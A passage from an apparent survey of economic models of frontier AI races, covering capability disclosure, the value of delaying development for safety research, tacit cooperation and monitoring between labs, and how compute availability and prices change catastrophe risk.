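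In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability can warn the public or stay silent. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning suggests that the laboratory is ahead. It also confirms the danger, which gives a rival less reason to hurry. The rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is likely enough to be advanced. This applies when the rival could still catch up, because news of an unbeatable lead would discourage it.

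Advanced laboratories have more to lose from a chase, so they stay silent more often, and the rival allows for this when it hears a warning. Suppose 60 percent of laboratories with such a finding are advanced, and speeding up is worthwhile for the rival only if the laboratory is at least 50 percent likely to be advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory's payoff falls by 2 and a less advanced one's by 1. Warning raises a laboratory's payoff by 1, but preparing the warning lowers it by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. In equilibrium, advanced laboratories warn 10 percent of the time and the others 15 percent, so half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories. The rival speeds up after a quarter of all warnings.

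If an outside reward doubles the benefit of warning, twice as many laboratories warn, but the rival now speeds up after half of the warnings, and chases become four times as common. Half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, so a regulator who looked only at who issued them would not notice the problem.

Voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident when the sender's only reward is a lower chance of that accident. A laboratory that accounts for the added danger from a chase and still warns must expect the defenders' response to reduce the danger by more. If there is an outside reward, a laboratory may warn for the money even if the chase does more harm than the defenders can prevent.

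Ding found no public evidence that Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI says it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

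## How much faster rival labs go when delay would build safety knowledge

In most of the race models so far, a firm learns nothing by waiting. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, safety knowledge grows every month and makes all later systems less dangerous, so a lab can weigh this benefit of delay against the risk of falling behind. Gan compares racing labs with labs under a common rule, a single limit on development that binds them all.

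In the scenario introduced earlier, three racing labs take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe on the way. Under the common rule that suits the labs best, they take 69 months and the probability is 6 percent. These are scenario numbers, not estimates. Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75 percent, and uses the model to explain why separate labs would go that fast.

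### Danger per month and danger per step

A lab's speed share (Gan calls it the research share) is the fraction of its compute that goes to capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get whatever is left. Capability runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Progress accelerates because the lab's compute keeps growing and better models help with the research. At full speed, a lab needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and 3 for the second.

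Danger comes from two sources, a distinction that goes back to Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and it builds up with every month the system is there. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability moves and not on how long the move takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion:

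hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × pace) × e^(−S).

Slowing down reduces the probability of catastrophe only if people learn fast enough during the delay. Suppose that state hazard accumulates at 1 percent a month, while the steps add a total hazard of 0.10 however long they take. If nobody learns anything, a 10-month climb has a total hazard of 0.20, or an 18 percent probability of catastrophe. A 20-month climb has a total hazard of 0.30, or 26 percent, because the steps are just as dangerous and the lab is exposed to the state hazard for twice as long. Now suppose that each month of safety research removes 22 percent of the remaining danger from both sources. The probability of catastrophe is then 7.1 percent for the 10-month climb and 5.8 percent for the 20-month climb.

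In Gan's scenario, the two sources contribute equally at full speed, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Each month of safety research removes about a twelfth of all later danger. After a year of this research, every later system is 36 percent as dangerous as it would have been without it.

### The value of a month

Gan sums the hazard over the whole period to get the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The value of a month is how much H falls when a lab cuts its research share just enough to finish one month later.

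When a lab puts half its compute into research, the extra knowledge from one more month lowers H by about 0.108. The extra month of exposure raises it by about 0.026. The net reduction, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month. If all the labs delayed by a month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

The value of delay shrinks as labs slow down, because a slower lab has already removed much of the danger. It is 5 percent a month at a research share of 11 percent, and 0.75 percent a month at a share of a third of a percent. Each lab keeps slowing until the drawbacks of another month of delay outweigh the benefits. Those drawbacks are much greater for a lab with rivals, so it slows down less.

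### Three stopping points

Under a common rule all the labs finish together, so one of them wins the prize whatever the pace. The only cost of a month's delay is that everyone waits longer for the payoff, which reduces its present value by the discount rate, r. Lowering H by 0.01 raises the chance of survival by 1 percent, so the labs can compare the two directly. They should accept another month as long as

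value of a month ≥ r.

Next suppose that N labs choose separately, but that a lottery awards the prize without regard to speed. If one lab delays by a month, it loses r as before. But only one of the N systems has become safer, and the total hazard falls by only one Nth of the value of a month. The lab accepts the delay if that fraction is at least r, or

value of a month ≥ Nr.

The step from r to Nr is the hazard externality, here the benefit to rivals that each lab ignores.

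In a real race, the lab's delay also hurts its chance of winning. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the contest rewards speed. When the labs are level, each has a chance of 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that chance by κ(N−1)/N². The damage depends on how much of the industry's value is at stake in the contest, a fraction that Gan calls π (unrelated to Polborn's π). As a proportion of everything the lab expects to receive, the loss is κ(N−1)π/N. Adding it to the discounting and multiplying by N gives

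value of a month ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Under these assumptions, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins 55 percent of the time, so labs that are behind are at a disadvantage but can still win.

If every lab that survives is worth 1 and the winner gets another 3, three labs are worth 6 in total, half of it the prize, and each expects 2. Waiting a month lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which lowers its expected value by 0.05, or 2.5 percent. Discounting raises the loss to 2.75 percent. Because the lab counts only a third of the danger it would remove by waiting, it waits only if the safety benefit of a month's delay is at least three times that loss, or 8.3 percent. The threshold would be 0.75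 percent without the contest and 0.25 percent under a common rule.

In this model, a lab loses only its own future value in a catastrophe, which corresponds to D = 0 in the baseline. Labs whose owners also feared for their lives would have a stronger reason to wait, so the reward for speed in the contest would have to be even larger to explain the same pace.

### What each force does to the outcome

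The table shows where three labs stop slowing down in each case. The third row covers labs that compete for the prize but take into account all the danger their own research creates.

| | Required value of a month | Research share | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
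| Contest, no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

A research share of 0.06 percent still allows progress in the model, because compute keeps doubling every six months, and after 69 months a lab has almost 3,000 times as much as at the start. The 69-month figure is therefore only as plausible as the assumption that chips would keep arriving at that rate through almost six years of deliberate restraint.

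Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out harm to everyone else, so a government would presumably want a risk below 6 percent. But the labs may have less time than the rule assumes. If a foreign rival limits the delay to 12 months, the best common research share is 7.7 percent, the period takes 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

How much of the gap between racing and the common rule is due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 points, or 91 percent of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the gap.

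Both figures are correct, because the two forces multiply each other. The 8.3 percent in the last row is three times 2.75 percent, which is what the lab loses from a month's delay. The loss is multiplied by three because the lab counts only a third of the danger. Without the contest, the factor of three applies to a loss of only 0.25 percent. If the externality is removed instead, the loss stays at 2.75 percent but isn't multiplied. Removing either force takes away most of the pressure to hurry, so whichever is removed second accounts for little of it. Gan also reports the average over the two orders, 65 percent. Reporting only the 91 percent would imply that the contest accounts for nearly all of the pressure, which the model doesn't support.

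### From two labs to five

In Gan's main version, each lab keeps its own compute when others enter. He scales the danger so that, at a given research share, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it is an odd description of the world, since each lab's system becomes safer whenever a competitor appears.

With two labs, the required value of a month is 5 percent, and each lab puts 11 percent of its compute into research. They finish in 27.7 months, with a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. With four or five labs, each puts 95 percent into research and they finish in 14.6 months, with an 81 percent probability of catastrophe. The share of compute going to research jumps from 11 to 50 to 95 percent because the value of a month changes little over that range, so a modest increase in the value a lab requires makes it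 go much faster.

At 95 percent, the labs have no compute left for customers. They can do this only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. A real lab would stop well short of 95 percent, if only because it needs revenue to buy next year's chips.

Alternatively, we can hold the danger of each lab's system constant, so that a fourth lab adds a fourth source of danger. Each lab then takes into account the same share of the danger it creates, and only the contest changes with the number of labs. Competitive pressure peaks at three labs and then falls, because each lab has a smaller chance of the prize and more of what it expects to receive is value it keeps even if it loses. Gan reports that the total risk still rises from one lab to five. Solving his condition with the same values gives the right-hand columns below.

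| Labs | Same total danger: research share | Same total danger: risk | Fixed danger per lab: research share | Fixed danger per lab: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | about 35% | about 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | about 44% | about 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | about 35% | about 87% |

With fixed danger per lab, five labs are as restrained as two, yet the risk is about 30 points higher, mostly because there are more systems that can go wrong. Adding labs also raises the risk in the first version, but there it does so by making every lab hurry. A regulator therefore can't tell from the total risk alone whether to worry about haste or the number of labs.

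### Where the numbers come from

The figures of 18 months, 75 percent and three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The project's staff offered them "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to make safe.

Gan infers the rate of learning from the same example. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of independent risk assessments could reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats this system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share and the stock of compute stops growing. He then works out how fast knowledge would have to grow for the pause to have that effect. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research changes the probability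 of catastrophe, so the central quantity in the model is based on one group's guess about a different policy.

Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share rather than predicting it from the prize. He then calculates how sensitive the contest must be for racing labs to choose that share, which gives κ = 0.075. The model is therefore not evidence that the contest is that strong. It shows that if labs race this fast in a world this dangerous, ordinary impatience and the hazard externality explain too little of their speed. A 50 percent share is at least not outlandish. Gan notes elsewhere that a leading lab, according to its 2026 accounts, spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers, though some of the rest may not be research of this kind.

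The result is sensitive to κ, which sets how strongly the contest rewards speed. If the contest rewards speed half as much, three labs put 8 percent into research and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it rewards speed twice as much, they reach the 95 percent limit. Doubling the full-speed period to 36 months changes the result less. After Gan refits the other values, removing the contest first still closes 92 percent of the gap.

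No value of κ makes labs choose 50 percent if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period packs the same danger into fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous. With a period of nine months, the value of a month peaks at a research share of 16 percent and falls beyond it. A lab whose rivals were at 50 percent would then do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as it could. If κ stays at 0.075, labs facing a 9- or 12-month period race at the 95 percent limit. No value of κ works either if the 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, or if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the danger.

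The 13-month limit may matter in practice. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 18-month example. If such AI did arrive before 2028, and the starting milestone of Gan's scenario had not been reached by November 2026, the scenario's period would last less than 14 months.

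### A scenario with less danger

Many people would put the danger well below 75 percent. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent probability to a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and Gan reruns the model using that figure as the danger at full speed. He considers it a cautious, low estimate, because a forecast that covers every possible future should be lower than one that assumes a race at full speed.

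| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month when racing | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Probability of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share if a lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share if each lab counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
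| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

Since there is less danger to remove, delay is worth less, and labs need less incentive to race. The 1.7 percent leaves only about one percentage point to come from the contest. A κ of roughly 0.01 is therefore enough to produce the same 50 percent research share, even though a year's head start then improves a lab's odds by only about 12 percent.

In the more dangerous scenario, labs slow down more if the reward for being first disappears than if each has to count all the danger it creates. In the less dangerous scenario, the order is reversed. Someone choosing between a policy that shares out the prize and one that makes labs answer for risk would therefore need to judge how dangerous AGI is.

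The calibration also breaks down if the risk of catastrophe in a full-speed race is below about 11.8 percent. At a risk of 10 percent and a 50 percent research share, a month of delay is worth 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that three labs require even without a contest. Impatience and the externality alone would push them past 50 percent. Surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed race either, so they don't establish that the industry is below the limit. They do leave the importance of the contest open to question.

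### When delay adds danger

Without safety learning, a month of delay has negative value at every research share in Gan's calibration, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a related argument about technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If any risky technology already exists, halting development is not safe, and faster development can bring protective technology sooner. They find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high.

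A late pause can add danger even when safety research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares the value of pausing at different points in the same 18-month period, for a single lab that then resumes its previous path. The benefit of a month's pause is the knowledge gained multiplied by the hazard still ahead. The downside is a month of state hazard from the lab's existing model, but no step hazard, because capability isn't increasing.

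At the start, there is a lot of hazard ahead and the existing model is fairly harmless, so a one-month pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. By month 15.9, the hazard a pause avoids equals the hazard the existing model poses during it, at roughly 0.08 each, and after that a pause makes catastrophe more likely. This turning point moves to month 16.7 if the lab shifts its research compute into safety work during the pause, and to month 14.8 if it gives all its compute to customers.

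The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view, that slowing down matters most late in the process. Haste is riskier then, and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research, so each month of delay is more useful. Its staff therefore criticise limits on the research share, because these add most of their delay while AI is still relatively weak.

Gan's own common rule is a good example of what they object to. At a research share of 0.06 percent, a lab spends about 64 of the 69 months on the first half of the capability scale. It spends less than 5 months on the second half, compared with 3 at full speed. The fall in risk from 75 to 6 percent therefore comes almost entirely from what people learn by studying the weaker systems. By the end, what they have learned has cut the hazard almost 400-fold, compared with less than fivefold in the race. It is hard to believe that five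 years spent on early models would protect so well against far more capable ones.

Gan tests how much the best timing depends on this, using a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety. If learning is equally productive throughout and knowledge never goes out of date, the lab should pause at once, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing at once is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the knowledge also loses its value as capability advances across the whole scale, the best time to pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then helps only slightly, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at once. The pause is also much less effective than when knowledge lasts, leaving a risk of 27 percent at best.

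Both papers also count danger only until the end of the period, because they assume that a top-level AI still under control could help make its successors safe. Under that assumption, late delay looks worse because finishing is the quickest way to end the danger. If the finished system remained dangerous, knowledge gained in the last months would keep protecting people after it arrived, and pausing shortly before the end would look better.

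## When firms can watch each other and slow down together

The labs in Gan's model choose their pace separately, and only a common rule slows them all down. If firms can see what their rivals are doing, each can slow down as long as the others do too, and speed up again if they don't. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when this is enough to keep two profit-seeking firms at a safe pace without a government or a contract.

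### A race against a moving safety level

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm that races for two units of time gains two units of capability. Safety, meaning the level of capability that people know how to handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below that level. Once that firm exceeds it, both firms face a hazard of disaster, which may grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Firms that advance with safety, at speed g, are pacing.

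Each unit of a firm's own capability raises the firm's profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers the firm's profit by β. (This α is unrelated to the one that measured how decisive a contest is.) The firm discounts future profit at a rate r. Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Each firm's profit then grows at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both pace.

Per unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40. In a race, the hazard works like extra discounting, because a firm may not survive to collect future profit. With a constant hazard of 0.9, racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345.

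The hazard can vary during a race. To compare races with different patterns of danger, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a permanent race from the safety level worth as much to firms as the actual race. In one example, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of capability above safety, which is as bad for racing firms as a constant hazard of 0.9.

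### Three regimes

If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1−g)(α−β), which is 0.5 in the example. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1−g)α, or 1.0, because its rival keeps advancing at full speed. The firms' choices depend on how the effective hazard compares with these two numbers.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Racing forever | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
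| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Cannot last |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1−g)α | Above 1.0 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

Below the lower cutoff, joint racing pays a firm more than joint pacing, and the firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff whatever its rivals do. A firm that races from a tie never falls behind, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. With a hazard of 0.4, for example, racing guarantees the firm 0.417, so it would not accept 0.40 from pacing.

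Above the upper cutoff, a leader whose capability is level with safety would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. With a hazard of 1.2, the danger it avoids outweighs the growth of 1.0 it gives up. This rules out a race in which both firms go at full speed whatever happens, but it doesn't make every path safe. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, just above the upper cutoff, in which a leader whose capability starts above the safety level races further ahead before waiting.

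Greater danger helps cooperation because it lowers the value of racing without changing the value of pacing. Pacing firms never enter the dangerous region, so they get 0.40 whether the hazard there is 0.4 or 4. A more dangerous technology can therefore lead to a safer outcome. Two firms that race forever at a constant hazard of 0.4 are certain to meet disaster eventually, whereas at 0.9 they might pace instead and never face any danger. In the baseline model, danger that a firm could not reduce gave it no reason to slow down, but here firms can avoid all of it by slowing down together.

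Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because pacing firms give up less growth. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can last if g is at least 0.1, and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium once g exceeds 0.55. But if the danger starts at zero and builds up with distance, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous. In the example, permanent racing remains an equilibrium however close g gets to 1, as long as the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of capability. Patience matters only when the danger builds up in this way, since the discount rate affects neither cutoff when the hazard is constant.

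### Two outcomes at the same level of danger

At a hazard of 0.9, the game resembles the stag hunt. Both firms would rather pace together than race, but each will race if it expects the other to, because slowing down alone wouldn't reduce the danger.

Even a leader has this problem. Suppose it is level with safety and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If it slows to the pace of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader if the rival then slows to the same pace, but 0.340 if the rival races on and the leader has to start racing again. Racing from the start would have been worth 0.345. The leader has to give up its lead before it finds out whether the rival will slow down too, and the model doesn't determine which outcome the firms will reach.

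A leader with more to lose won't let its rival catch up in the hope that the rival will then pace. In the example, a lead of about 0.29 units raises the leader's profit by a third compared with a tie. Any larger lead is worth keeping even if the rival were certain to pace after catching up.

Whether two tied firms slow down together also depends on how far ahead of safety they already are. If they are above the safety level, they have to pause until safety catches up. Their profits stop growing during the pause, and the danger continues because it comes from systems that already exist (Gan would call this state hazard). With a constant hazard of 0.9, they will wait only if safety is less than about 0.06 units of capability behind them, a gap that safety takes about 0.12 units of time to close. If safety is further behind, they race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started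 level with it.

### The threat that keeps both firms pacing

The simplest way to sustain pacing is what game theorists call a grim trigger. Both firms pace until either one races, and then both race forever. When each firm sees the other's speed immediately, a firm that cheats gains no lead before its rival responds. Cheating only replaces joint pacing, worth 0.40, with joint racing, worth 0.345.

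The threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races, at least up to a hazard of 1.0. Above that, a firm might not want to carry out the threat, but pacing no longer depends on it. Fudenberg and Koh show that the grim trigger works for many other profit functions as long as the hazard stays below the upper cutoff. The firms can then pace forever if and only if neither will ever become capable enough to prefer a joint race. If one firm expects to prefer a joint race later, when its products are better, the firms can't pace forever, even if both prefer pacing today.

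Firms that cooperate don't necessarily choose safety. If they are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns than by pacing, with each holding back while the other develops above the safety level. This exposes them and everyone else to danger that pacing would have avoided. In the example, the discount rate is too high for taking turns to work.

### Hidden internal models

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals see a company's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, poses no danger and is invisible to the rival.

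Suppose one firm secretly starts to race. When its first faster model comes out, the rival notices and starts racing as well, but the rival's own faster models take another L to reach the market. For that long, the cheat sells improving products against a rival whose products still advance at speed g. Its profit grows at α − βg = 1.5 during this period and at α − β = 1 afterwards. After subtracting these rates from the discount rate plus the hazard, 3.9, the value of a future unit of time shrinks at a rate of 2.4 and then 2.9. Counted from the first faster release, cheating is therefore worth

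B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

This is a weighted average of 1/2.4 = 0.417, which the cheat would get if its rival never responded, and 1/2.9 = 0.345, which it would get if the rival responded at once. A longer lag shifts the weight towards the first value. Pacing is worth 0.40, and B(L) reaches that value when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L = 0.61. With a longer lag, cheating is worth more than pacing, and pacing collapses. At L = 0.61, a cheat would build up a lead of 0.30 units before its rival's response took effect, and would earn 36 percent more than in a level race for as long as that race lasted.

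The longest lag that still sustains pacing depends heavily on the danger.

| Constant hazard | Value of joint racing | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.334 | 1.50 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.333 or less | No limit |

Transparency is most valuable near the lower cutoff, where pacing is only slightly better than racing and even a brief secret lead is tempting. At 1.0, a firm that cheated would gain nothing even if its rival never responded. But joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag in this version, so transparency can make pacing possible but does not ensure it.

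These lags don't translate into a reporting deadline. A discount rate of 3 per unit of time corresponds to 10 percent a year only if a unit lasts 30 years, and the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.9 would then be 18 years. Fudenberg and Koh draw a more modest practical conclusion, that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR, inside the company. This would shorten the lag without requiring companies to release models sooner.

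The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful. METR published a report in May 2026 on the risks of misaligned AI agents that companies use internally. If such systems are dangerous before they earn any money, cheating is less attractive than the formula implies. However, the rival and the public could then face the danger for some time before they learned of it.

### Proving that a firm has stopped

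A rival also needs to know when a firm has slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops development can never restart, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Until the rival learns of it, the firm that stopped falls further behind while the danger keeps growing or at least persists. If the news arrives too slowly, stopping first is never worthwhile, and in one equilibrium the firms race until disaster.

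With exponential profits and a constant hazard λ, news must arrive at a rate of at least rα/(λ − α + β) to rule this out. For r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, the rate is 1/15, so the average delay can be at most 15 units of time. Greater danger again makes cooperation easier, because firms can tolerate a longer delay. But even when news arrives fast enough, each firm would prefer the other to stop first, and both may continue for a while in the hope that the other will stop. In the general model, if news is fast enough, they overshoot the point where they would have stopped with perfect information by an expected distance of the same order as the average delay.

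Faster news can also do harm if firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop. Suppose, with the same values, that each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If the average delay in news is longer than about 2.3 units of time, the firms can still stop simultaneously, because waiting for proof would take too long. If the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3, each firm prefers to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, news is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse.

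### Waiting in order to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives competitors a reason to wait that doesn't depend on threats. Each of two states has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait or try to use any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A stronger version is more likely to win the race, but a state that uses the strongest version it can build is more likely to cause a disaster than one that holds back a little. At level 3, a state can use the technology without danger. Winning is worth 0, disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is enmity.

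Suppose two states are tied at level 2, and each has a cautious version with a 45 percent chance of winning, a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. If both wait, one of them eventually reaches level 3 and wins safely, so each has an expected payoff of −e/2. Compared with waiting, a state that uses its cautious version now gains e/2 if it wins and loses 1 − e/2 if there is a disaster. The average gain is 0.25e − 0.05, which is positive only if e is above 0.2. Less hostile states, with e below 0.2, wait as long as their riskier versions are also too dangerous to be worth using.

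A state in this model waits because it may soon be able to win safely. The model excludes threats to punish a rival, since it covers only strategies that depend on the states' current knowledge. Punishment would also be difficult, because the race ends as soon as somebody wins. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, nobody ever wins outright, so a firm that cheats faces the consequences later.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can increase total risk, because competitors respond by using more dangerous versions. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states use the strongest version they have at every stage if an attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can be content to wait, and above 20 percent the leader can too. A safety improvement that cut the chance of an attempt causing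 a disaster from 18 to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same trap. If researchers reduced the hazard above the safety level from 0.9 to 0.4, two pacing firms would start to race. Raising the safety level faster has the opposite effect when the hazard is constant, because the firms can advance faster without entering danger. So whether safety research supports restraint depends on whether it makes more capability safe or only makes unsafe capability less dangerous.

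### Two firms, clear signals and free safety

The pacing results cover two firms, but the limit in *Racing to Ruin* on how far firms go under perfect observation applies to any number of firms. The last active firm would stop by itself, the second-to-last knows this, and the same reasoning carries back to the first. For this argument, Fudenberg and Koh assume that every firm is rational and every stop is visible. A third firm that always raced would undermine pacing between the other two, because its system would eventually determine the danger.

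Both firms in the model also know the exact safety level, which no real company does. A firm that honestly overestimated the safety level would appear to its rival to be cheating, and under a grim trigger that would end cooperation permanently. Suppose such false alarms occur once per unit of time on average. In the example with immediate detection, the value of pacing falls only from 0.40 to 0.384, so firms would still want to try it. But pacing would last just one unit of time on average before a permanent race began. A milder punishment might preserve more cooperation, but it would also deter cheating less.

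In the main model, safety improves without any spending by the firms, and they can't affect its progress. Each firm chooses only its speed, whereas in the baseline it divides resources between speed and safety. If a firm that slowed down moved some of its researchers to safety, g would rise and pacing would become more attractive. If people mainly learned about safety by studying the newest models, slower development could lower g instead. If the firms had to pay for safety research themselves, each would benefit from the other's spending and could keep pace with safety while leaving its rival to pay for the research.

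## What more compute or better safety methods do

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but it can raise or lower the conditional doom risk. The direction depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical market size, above which winning is worth less than nothing. In a market with few firms, extra resources can go toward safety as well as speed, as the researchers explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In a crowded market, extra resources make the race more dangerous. Limiting chips could therefore increase the risk in a small industry, as could subsidizing them in a large one.

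### Why the number of firms matters

The baseline model can show how this happens if it has a clock and a variable budget. Let each firm divide its resources between an amount x for speed and an amount y for safety. Speed spending of x gives a hazard of x of reaching AGI, and firms discount the future at a rate ρ. Let v be the value of winning before the winner knows whether its system is safe, or qV − (1−q)D. In a symmetric equilibrium,

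ρv + (n−1)xqV = xq′(V+D)(ρ+nx).

With ρ = 0, this is the baseline condition from earlier. Dividing by x makes the effect of resources easier to see:

ρv/x + (n−1)qV = q′(V+D)(ρ+nx).

The left side is the pressure to go faster, and the right side is the reason to spend on safety. When all firms get richer and x rises, the right side grows and the term ρv/x shrinks towards zero. If v is positive, that term gives firms a reason to hurry, so as it shrinks they go slower than their budgets allow and spend some of the new money on safety.

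If v is negative, the same term reduces the firm's incentive to go fast, because a firm that expects even victory to be bad benefits from delaying the end of the race. When its rivals are faster, its own restraint delays the end by less, so this effect weakens. As long as safety work doesn't have increasing returns, safety spending rises with resources whenever v is at least zero. It can fall only when v is negative enough for the weakening of this effect to outweigh the growth of the right side.

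For example, suppose the chance of survival is 0.9 times the square root of y, with V = 1, D = 3, and time measured so that ρ = 1. If two firms have 0.8 units of resources each, the doom risk is 22.6 percent. With 1 unit each, it falls to 17.7 percent, because the firms put the extra resources into safety as well as speed.

With ten firms, raising each firm's resources from 0.68 to 0.70 raises the doom risk from 29.0 to 29.5 percent. Each firm spends almost 50 percent more on speed and slightly less on safety. Winning is worth about −0.16 before the increase. At 0.68, there is also an equilibrium in which no firm builds AGI, because a firm that built it alone would expect a small loss. At 0.70, a lone builder would expect a small gain, so that equilibrium disappears.

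Above 0.70, safety spending rises again, and with 1 unit each the ten firms face a risk of 22.3 percent. The example reproduces the direction of the result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* but not its exact cutoff, since the reversal here begins somewhat below v = 0. The reversal is also small and covers a narrow range. The example still backs Dziuda's sequence of limiting the number of competitors first and supporting them afterwards.

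### Cheaper and dearer compute

Governments are more likely to change the price of computing power than to hand it out. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the effect of that price depends on technology. A firm's performance p and the odds s that it avoids a disaster are

p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ).

The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with compute. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

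Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a firm with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster (4 to 1 odds) doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, that chance rises to 83 percent. If θ is 1, it stays the same. If θ is 1.5, it falls to 77 percent, because the system has become more capable faster than the firm has learned to control it.

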